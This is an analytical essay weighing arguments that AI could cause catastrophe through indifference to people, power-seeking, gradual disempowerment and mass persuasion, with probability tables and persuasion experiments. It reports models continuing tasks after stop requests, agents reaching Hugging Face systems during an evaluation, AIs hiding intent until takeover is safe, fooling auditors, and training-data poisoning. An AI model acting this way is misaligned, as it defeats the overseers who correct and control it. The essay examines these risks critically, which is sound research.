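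His point about harm is harder to assess. A model that puts finishing a coding task ahead of a request to stop might still stop if it realised that continuing would kill people. Thorstad notes that an existential catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals an agent could have, including any concern for human welfare. Researchers cannot responsibly test this with a real catastrophe, and in a fictional one the model may again be role-playing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, think this may limit how good the evidence for the most dangerous behaviour can be.

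Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. None of the studies gave strong grounds for generalising from the test to real use. The reviewers also suspect that their selection favoured striking positive results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

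Researchers can design better tests without waiting for a catastrophe. *ShutdownMod* measured only what a model does after someone asks it to stop, so a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would have scored perfectly. The models' goals also came from the tasks they were given, whereas the argument for catastrophe is mainly about goals that a system acquires in training. Biyani and colleagues suggest running the same test on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and giving agents a chance to influence whether the request to stop arrives.

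## How indifference to people could end in catastrophe

People have so far been able to stop the AI systems that misbehaved, but the indifference argument is about a system too powerful for them to stop.

### Indifference and hostility

In 2008, Yudkowsky remarked that an AI could use our atoms without hating us. He later put this in economic terms in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) quotes him as saying that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for a paperclip maximiser, because it could turn your atoms into paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

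A hostile system might hunt for survivors on a remote island even if it gained nothing, while an indifferent one would go there only if it wanted something on the island or thought the islanders could interfere. An indifferent system would also make a deal with people whenever that served it better than force. But appeals to its conscience would be useless, and people would be safe only as long as harming them wasn't worth the trouble.

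Such a system might take things people need, like farmland, water and electricity. People could live on a small fraction of the Earth's resources, but a system with an open-ended goal would eventually have a use for that fraction too.

An indifferent AI might also get rid of people because they could switch it off or build a rival AI with different goals. This motive is strongest early on, while people can still fight back. Disabling governments and chip factories might be enough to stop them, but an indifferent system would have no objection to killing everyone if that were easier. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) imagines microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once.

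Finally, people could die from side effects that the system had no reason to avoid. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If an automated economy's energy use grew by 10% a year from today's level, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 90 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which would warm the planet by roughly 50 °C unless the system found a way to remove it. That much warming would kill people, though machines might tolerate it.

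### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly be indifferent to people in this way. Developers train a modern AI without designing its motives, and nobody can inspect the trained system to find out what those motives are. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste sweet but supply almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to relate to its training in similarly odd ways.

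They argue that hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of happy, free people. A superintelligence might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets, but it could probably find or build something that suited it better. They think it would win a conflict by means nobody can predict, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing how.

The end of this argument is more convincing than the beginning. If a system were far more capable than all of humanity and gave people no weight, their survival would depend mostly on luck. But odd preferences could still include some concern for people, especially in a system that learned from human writing. Carlsmith also points out that developers can shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring control. He notes that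 chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's version of the argument covers any misaligned system that seeks power, whether it is completely indifferent to people or cares about them too little. All of his premises concern what will happen by 2070, and he assigns each one a probability on the assumption that the premises above it are true.

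| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
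| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave only 40% to the premise about the difficulty of alignment because a system only has to be safe in the situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. He thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot. On the premise about disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale could still fall far short of ending human control.

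Modest increases in the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises are enough to reach his later estimate of more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five brings the overall probability to about 12%.

The total changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. If we were certain that people would build such agents by 2070, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. So even very fast progress in AI would not make the estimate high unless it also changed the later premises. Doubling the probability that alignment is hard, to 80%, would double the total to about 10%. Cutting the probability that damage grows into disempowerment from 40% to 4% would cut the total to about 0.5%.

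When Carlsmith put in his own low and high estimates for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The calculation is therefore most useful for finding where two people disagree.

### Does splitting up the argument lower the answer?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method tends to give probabilities that are much too low. Someone trying to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so an argument with n steps will get a total probability near 1/2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject.

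Part of the problem is that people forget to update their estimates for later steps on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but both depend on how competently society handles AI. Each has a 90% chance if society is incompetent and a 10% chance if it is competent. If both kinds of society are equally likely, the chance of both steps happening is 41%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying 50% by 50%. Once the first step has happened, society is probably incompetent, so the chance of the second rises to 82%.

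Carlsmith anticipated the objection and also gave a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again come to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent.

Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring many steps, so that people survive if any one of them fails. One could just as easily say that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Giving these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, and that some predictions do have many parts, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery. *Conjunctive vs.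 disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same contrast. In Carlsmith's model, every condition has to hold for catastrophe to happen, while in Soares's any one of several is enough.

However, the format explains little of their disagreement. When Soares assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, he got an overall probability of about 69%. He gave 90% for the difficulty of alignment and 95% for disempowerment, while Carlsmith gave 40% for both.

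Soares and Carlsmith disagree partly about warning signs. Soares thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there might never be a warning. If one came, he expects society would waste it, as he thinks it wasted the lessons of Covid-19. Carlsmith finds the comparison to Covid-19 fairly compelling, but he thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, governments might ban the research and even threaten to bomb countries that built large computing clusters.

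### How a system could gain enough power

A system might be much better than people at the relevant tasks. Carlsmith notes that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, and that a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. These differences suggest that a system could far exceed human ability, although speed alone wouldn't give it power.

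Soares argues that better thinking can make a sudden difference. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found this example persuasive but pointed out that many technologies improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. If AI also improves gradually, defenders may have systems nearly as good as the attacker's. He also found it harder to tell a convincing story of takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking ability.

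A large number of AIs could make up for a smaller advantage in ability. Holden Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. For this route to work, the copies would have to cooperate, as Bales and colleagues note. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can cooperate without permission, although many agents did not join in.

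Competition might also lead people to hand power to AI systems voluntarily. Safety measures can make a system slower, more expensive or less capable, so a cautious company or army may fall behind a reckless one. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system could behave well for years after people start using it, because seizing power too soon would risk detection. It might act only after something else had weakened society.

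### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

Many accounts of how AI could gain superior ability rely on it improving itself very quickly. Bales and colleagues set out the philosopher David Chalmers's argument, which depends on a "proportionality thesis" that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI could design a successor 10% more capable, 50 generations would multiply ability by more than 100. If the gain instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

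Thorstad expects the rapid growth of recent decades to level off, and argues that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe the proportionality thesis. Bales and colleagues add that the thesis may not make sense, since we can sometimes rank two minds without being able to say that one is 10% more intelligent. But they think the thesis is less outlandish than it looks. It only needs to hold until AI is far beyond human level, and the gains could come slowly, through trial and error or through human engineers using ideas from AI.

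If Thorstad is right, a single system is much less likely to overtake the world within days or weeks. People would then have more time to notice and fix problems. A takeover would still be possible by many copies of a roughly human-level system, or by systems that already ran much of the economy.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will arrive over decades. After a capable model is built, companies have to make useful products from it, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to change their layout and working methods. In dangerous settings, regulation and the need for reliability slow adoption further.

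They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They think a system that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. They expect people to keep control through ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limited access, and much human work to consist of supervising AI.

This objection is strong against scenarios in which people give an untested system control of the world. It is weaker against a system that passes the small tests because it understands they are tests. It also assumes that a system can't affect the outside world until people adopt it, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, before any customer had decided to trust them. Still, a break-in requires far less ability than running power stations and factories without human help, and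 an AI that killed everyone before it could run them would soon lose its electricity.

### Would slight concern be enough?

The argument so far assumes that an AI would give no weight to people. Heylighen doubts that this could be true of language models. He argues that they absorb values from human writing and lack the drives that could bring them into competition with people. Evolution gave living things an urge to survive and reproduce, whereas a language model produces outputs for others and takes its goals from their requests. This is a good reason not to expect language models to seek dominance as animals do, but the indifference argument doesn't depend on such a drive, because a system could take resources merely to finish a task someone gave it.

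Even very slight concern might save people, because keeping them alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. But having vast resources would not by itself make a superintelligence generous. In a 2024 essay on why superintelligences would not spare the Earth a little sunlight, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares asking a superintelligence for this share to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

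The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have argued that an AI might care about people a tiny amount, and that this could be enough for it to spare them if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. They don't expect it to spare people just because it has plenty of resources. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but the chance that most people would die because of one at only 11%.

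Slight concern for people protects them much better after an AI takeover than during one. Suppose an AI values human survival at one billionth of everything else it could gain. After a takeover, it would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output to keep people alive, because that loss is less than half the value it places on their survival. But if sparing people during the takeover raised its risk of failure by one in a million, the expected loss would be a thousand times that value, so it would not spare them.

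An AI would also have to care about people in the right way. One that cared slightly about human life might keep a few thousand people in a reserve, or replace people with similar beings it preferred. Even if everyone survived comfortably, humanity could still lose its long-term potential, which is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition.

### Trade and legal rights

An AI that cared nothing for people might still not harm them if it gained more from trading with them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving suitable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that without such rights, people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack first even though both would prefer peace.

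Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each side gets 1 if both attack and 3 if both hold back. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. If peaceful trade adds 2 for each side, mutual peace gives each side 5, so neither has a reason to attack a peaceful partner. But an AI that expects people to attack will still do better by attacking, so the rights would have to be credible. An AI would gain little from a contract if people could delete the AI when payment was due.

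Yudkowsky objects that the usual economic case for trade doesn't show that the stronger party will keep trading. Under the principle of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the stronger side might gain more by taking what the weaker side owns. Horses were still useful for some work after cars arrived, but many were sent to slaughter because their work was worth less than it cost to keep them.

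In the example, an AI strong enough to get 6 from a surprise attack would no longer prefer peace. As AI improves, human work will probably be worth less to it and victory will become easier. Legal rights for AIs therefore look most useful while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. These rights might then give people more time to solve the alignment problem, but they could also help AIs accumulate wealth and so gain power legally.

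### Is losing power always a catastrophe?

Carlsmith gave a 95% probability to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but admitted he hadn't thought about it much. Thorstad lists several ways to reject it. Some philosophers think creating happy people does not make the world better, and others think our descendants might suffer. Whatever replaced us might also be wiser and more numerous.

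Thorstad also points to work by Adam Bales, which distinguishes several notions of disempowerment and questions whether the most troubling kinds will come about. Disempowerment could mean that people lose any say over distant galaxies but still govern their own countries. They might instead lose their governments but keep their homes, families and freedom of movement. Or they might lose control of everything, including whether they live. Most people would call the last of these a catastrophe, but whether losing distant galaxies would be one is much more debatable.

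Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI could be right, particularly if some systems are conscious and have legitimate claims to political rights. He objects to AI forcing this on people before they understand what is at stake. That seems reasonable, although an unwanted change isn't necessarily disastrous. Lowering this premise to 50% would give an overall probability of about 2.7%, so it affects the estimate, but less than the disagreement about alignment does.

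### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

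If AI companies paid nearly all of a country's taxes and AI ran most of its army and civil service, a strike would no longer stop the economy, and the government could ignore protests without losing much revenue. People might still have the vote, but companies could use their wealth to influence the laws, and AI could produce most of the news that voters see. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. Anyone who refused to use AI would fall behind, so adopting it could make sense for each person even if nearly everyone disliked the result.

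In this scenario, it is institutions that are indifferent to people. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Slow adoption wouldn't prevent one either, since the process could take decades. Because this scenario doesn't require any misaligned system to seek power, Carlsmith's estimate leaves it out.

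Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some precedent. Their governments need less from taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. But even these governments need people to run the country and keep order, and people elsewhere have won rights and pensions that don't depend on being useful. Voters could also tax AI companies, give everyone a share of the profits and ask their own AI advisers to warn them when they were losing influence. These remedies would be much easier to adopt while people still had enough economic and political power to insist on them.

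## How mass misinformation and persuasion could lead to catastrophe

The remedies for gradual disempowerment depend on people noticing that they are losing influence and agreeing on what to do about it. AI could make both harder by changing what large numbers of people believe.

### Misinformation, persuasion and manipulation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Someone who passes on a false report that polling stations have closed early is spreading misinformation even if she believes it. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through communication, whether what is communicated is true or false. A chatbot that gives a voter good reasons to support a higher minimum wage is persuading him. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as when a companion chatbot tells a lonely user it will be heartbroken unless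 he votes for a certain candidate.

The argument covers more than misinformation, because true statements can also mislead people. Suppose a chatbot knows 60 sound points in favour of a peace treaty and 40 against it. If it tells voters only the 40, every sentence will pass a fact-check, but the voters will be badly misled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that AI beats expert debaters by supplying more information more quickly. A system that can do this can also choose what to leave out, and rules against falsehood would not stop it.

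### Harari's argument

Harari argues that almost all human culture consists of language. Human rights aren't in our DNA, so people created them by telling stories and writing laws. Banknotes are coloured paper, and more than 90% of money is just digital information. Money has value because of the stories that bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency gurus tell about it. A machine that told stories and wrote laws better than the average person could therefore change these institutions without a body or a weapon. In his talk *AI and the Future of Humanity*, Harari calls language the "master key" to institutions "from banks to temples".

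He thinks AI can produce new ideas, unlike the printing press and radio, which only spread human ones. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory treated anonymous online messages as a sacred text. As far as anyone knows, people wrote those messages, but a machine might write the next such text. People may also spend hours arguing about abortion or the war in Ukraine with bots they take to be human. Their arguments can't persuade a bot, which can keep refining its messages until it changes their minds.

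According to *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Philosophy Now's review of his 2024 book, Harari thinks democracy faces the opposite dangers of digital totalitarianism and digital anarchy, in which people deliberately create chaos in public debate.

Harari is issuing a warning and doesn't set out his premises, but the argument seems to need four:

1. Institutions depend on shared beliefs.
2. AI can change beliefs cheaply and widely.
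3. Defences will not keep pace.
4. The changed beliefs lead to global harm.

### How fragile shared beliefs are

Institutions depend on shared beliefs, but some of these beliefs are harder to change than Harari suggests. A shopkeeper accepts banknotes because she expects other people to accept them, and telling her that money is only a story won't change that expectation.

Her expectations could change quickly, though, if she saw other people refusing banknotes. Bank runs are similar. If a bank has enough cash to pay out 10% of its deposits, a customer who expects others to withdraw more than that has a reason to withdraw first, even if she knows that the rumour behind the panic is false. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* describes a workshop scenario in which false reports and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) surge online during a banking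 panic, and the national financial system is close to collapse by the end of the day. Governments have deposit insurance and emergency loans for such cases, so a bank's survival doesn't depend only on what people believe.

### Artificial crowds

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI lets influence campaigns reach unprecedented scale and precision. They are most worried about swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. Older bots could be detected because they behaved alike, but each account in a swarm could have its own face, slang and posting times. A swarm could also test millions of small variations on a message and spread whichever worked best.

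Swarms could fake widespread agreement, which matters because people often take their opinions from their peers. This would also undermine the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's average judgement to be better than an expert's. Suppose n people each make an error of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

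If 1,000 people make estimates with independent errors, the typical error of their average is about 3% of one person's. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is just 0.1, it is about 32%, and asking more people barely helps. An AI swarm that gives everyone the same false impression raises ρ.

### Whether defences will keep pace

Schroeder and colleagues expect a lasting arms race between detection and evasion. They suggest monitoring platforms for suspicious coordination, which doesn't require deciding what is true. They also suggest letting people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. But operators could train swarms to imitate real grassroots campaigns. Platforms may also be slow to act, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. However, platforms would lose money if many users left, so they have some reason to limit the problem.

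Harari's first proposal is a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. This would help with honest companies, but a foreign propagandist could ignore it.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, gives a different reason why defences might fall short. An epistemically secure society reliably protects the ways it produces, shares and assesses information. Seger is concerned that the level of security societies need to handle the crises they face is rising, though she doesn't claim that the present situation is especially dire or about to get much worse. If she is right, a society's epistemic security could become inadequate even if its public debate doesn't get any worse.

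However, nobody has shown that defences will fail. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and see some encouraging trends, such as growing scepticism about unverified content.

### A small group gains lasting control

The premise that changed beliefs lead to global harm has the most work to do, and there are at least four routes through it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that persuasive AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could together let a small group lock in its control over society. Totalitarian governments have usually needed millions of willing officials, but with AI they might need very few. Such regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as a dictator's death, but an AI system that helped run the government wouldn't die. The group could also control what people believed, either because only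 a few organisations could build the best AI or because people overwhelmed by disinformation trusted only a few sources.

Swarms might help such a group take power in the first place. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a swarm spreading doubts about courts, electoral commissions and statistics offices until people accept "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. Deepfakes of invented civic leaders could appear to endorse such measures.

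*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. An argument that it leads to one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Here, surveillance and weapons seem to provide most of that explanation. Propaganda could help a group win power and discourage resistance, but it seems unlikely to keep everyone obedient for centuries on its own.

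### A society cannot agree on the facts in a crisis

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), Seger, Avin and colleagues used workshops to explore how societies might fail to respond to crises. The six scenarios included a pandemic, an economic collapse and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. In *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) explains that people are less likely to act together if they disagree about what the crisis is or whether a response will work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, false claims about cures, face coverings and the origins of the virus made a unified response harder.

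A small amount of persuasion can matter a lot. Suppose a quarantine works only if 80% of people comply, and 90% would normally do so. The quarantine will fail if misinformation dissuades slightly more than one in nine of those people. If 99% would normally comply, it would still work after misinformation dissuaded the same share.

Misinformation could lead to catastrophe by making another disaster worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents, and markets crash. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people too divided to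 restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, so the scenario is a more convincing route to catastrophe than to existential catastrophe. It also contains so many other disasters that it is hard to tell how much the misinformation contributes.

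### People are incited to destroy

Propaganda can also lead people to kill. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how American newspapers in the late 19th century called for war with Spain because they thought war stories would sell. Another of the 2020 workshop scenarios was xenophobic ethnic cleansing.

The 1994 Rwandan genocide is a rare case in which someone has tried to measure the effect of propaganda on violence. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda is hilly, so some villages received the signal better than others. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used village-level data to estimate how much the broadcasts increased participation in the killing. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10% of the violence.

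The broadcasts also affected places they didn't reach. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that they caused more militia violence by spreading participation to neighbouring villages than by influencing listeners directly. In a 2012 version of the study, he suggested that radio can increase violence by helping people coordinate, whether or not its content persuades them. A listener who knows that his neighbours heard the same call may expect them to join in.

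The estimate is uncertain, partly because it relies on where people could receive the station rather than on who listened. Some people in range may have had no radio, and others may have listened elsewhere. The political scientist Scott Straus also argues that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that an estimate of the station's effect can't disprove this. All the villages were in a country where mass violence was under way, so comparing them can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

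Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, thought the media played a larger role. The Journalist's Resource quotes him as saying that hate media were instrumental in "laying the groundwork for genocide". He could be right even if the 10% estimate is accurate, because years of propaganda may have affected the whole country, including villages without reception.

The case supports the claim that mass media can greatly increase violence, even when everyone hears the same crude message. But RTLM had a government and armed militias on its side, and most of the violence would apparently have happened without it. A swarm could reach more people than a radio station but could not supply the militias. The genocide was also confined to one country. To cause global harm, AI propaganda would probably have to help start a war between major powers or influence people with access to nuclear or biological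 weapons.

### An AI system talks its way into power

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to form emotional bonds with chatbots, and some to demand rights or autonomy for the chatbots. Lemoine's attachment to Google's chatbot was an early case. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the more direct danger that a misaligned system could persuade its auditors.

Suppose five auditors must all approve a system, and it has a 20% chance of fooling each one. If the chances are independent, it will fool all five about 0.03% of the time. If an argument that works on one auditor works on all of them, it will fool all five 20% of the time. Auditors can reduce the danger by using different methods and relying on records of what the system has done instead of what it tells them.

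The danger from a misaligned system depends on the system wanting power, as does the rest of the indifference argument. But people could demand autonomy for a chatbot even if it wanted nothing.

### Do people believe what they are told?

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. There is already far more misinformation online than anyone could read, and most people see little of it. Those who see a lot tend to seek it out because it suits their views or because they distrust mainstream sources. Producing more of it would therefore have little effect, and making it more convincing might not make much difference either, since crude fakes already satisfy the people who want them. Simon and Altay's later work on AI in elections is similarly sceptical.

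Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge some evidence for this view. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a propaganda campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a flood of fake articles will transform public opinion. It seems weaker against chatbots, because people consult them for many reasons besides confirming their views. Malicious actors also would not have to create an audience if they gained control of AI systems that people already rely on for political information, a risk that Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn about in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

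The objection also has little bearing on incitement, which doesn't require changing what most people think. If a message reached 100 million people and moved one in 100,000 to violence, that would produce 1,000 attackers, but an opinion poll would show no change. A campaign can also spread distrust without convincing anyone. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators might welcome being exposed, because news that many accounts are fake could make people doubt the real ones.

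### Would rival persuaders cancel out?

Campaigns, companies and governments will all have persuasive AI, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that their efforts will cancel out the way rival advertising often does. Online platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, and groups trying to protect democracy can't ethically use deception or impersonation. Access could also be unequal, and Hackenburg and colleagues think a campaign with the most capable AI might beat rivals who have a better case.

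Two equally persuasive AI swarms can still do damage if they reach different people. Suppose everyone's support for a policy is 50 out of 100. One swarm moves half the population up to 70, and its rival moves the other half down to 30. The average is still 50, but the society will now find it much harder to agree in a crisis.

Competition probably helps most against a small group that wants lasting control, since rivals can expose its false claims. This protection disappears if the group can silence its rivals.

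### AI as a corrector of false beliefs

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then discussed those reasons with them and offered evidence against the theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This suggests that evidence can still persuade people who believe misinformation.

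The result also makes the premise about defences less certain. Millions of people already ask AI questions, and if it usually answers accurately, they may become better informed. Companies that sell AI as a source of advice have some reason to keep it accurate.

But Hackenburg and colleagues note that other research has found AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a government offering a fact-checking AI that corrects most misconceptions but gives false information about human rights abuses. People might believe it about the abuses because it was right about other things.

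Propagandists can also try to plant falsehoods in an AI's training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that gathers text for training language models. An AI that learned these falsehoods in training would be poor at correcting them.

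### How persuasive AI would have to be

Only one of the four routes seems likely to need superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasion well beyond what the most skilled people can manage.

| Route | Persuasion needed | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A small group gains lasting control | Ordinary propaganda may be enough | The group can watch and coerce people, and nobody can remove it |
| A society can't agree in a crisis | Enough to spread doubt | The crisis is severe enough to cause global harm |
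| People are incited to destroy | Ordinary propaganda may be enough | Some of them have very destructive weapons, or they start a major war |
| An AI system talks its way into power | Possibly superhuman, if the people in charge are careful | The system or its supporters use the power in a harmful way |

AI can beat champion debaters at changing people's views on policy in a text conversation, so by one standard it is already superhuman at persuasion. But getting a trained official to hand over control of weapons is much harder, because he has strong reasons to refuse and other people also guard the weapons. An AI system might not need to persuade him if governments and companies were already handing over control to save money or keep up with their rivals.

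## How well AI persuades, in experiments and in elections

The claim that AI can change many people's beliefs cheaply is the easiest premise of the mass misinformation argument to test. Researchers have run several large experiments on it since late 2024, and campaigns and propagandists could try similar methods on real voters in the 2026 US midterm elections.

### How the experiments work

A typical experiment asks people how strongly they agree with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random either to a chatbot with instructions to change their mind or to a control group, whose members usually chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again. The effect is

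average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

usually with an adjustment for people's first answers. If both groups start at 50, the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group ends at 52, the effect is 10 points. The control group's 2 points show that ratings can drift even when nobody argues for the policy.

A shift of 10 points is an average, so everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people by 50 and the rest not at all. The average doesn't show how many people changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, while someone who goes from 45 to 55 now supports it. Some studies count supporters instead, so their figures aren't directly comparable with shifts on the scale.

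The experiments randomly assign participants to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to be in a comparison group, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversation caused it. The difference is weaker evidence of how the general public would respond, because most participants take online surveys for money.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led three of the main studies. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot shifted people's views by 9.4 points.

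Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The *Science* study also compared several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
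|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| An open model chooses its replies with a reward model | 2.3 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

If the trend continued, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would gain 3.2 points. That is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart, so how companies train their models may matter more than how large they make them.

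For the third row, the researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models. Anyone can download and alter an open model like Llama, so safeguards on the leading commercial models won't stop propagandists from getting an effective persuader.

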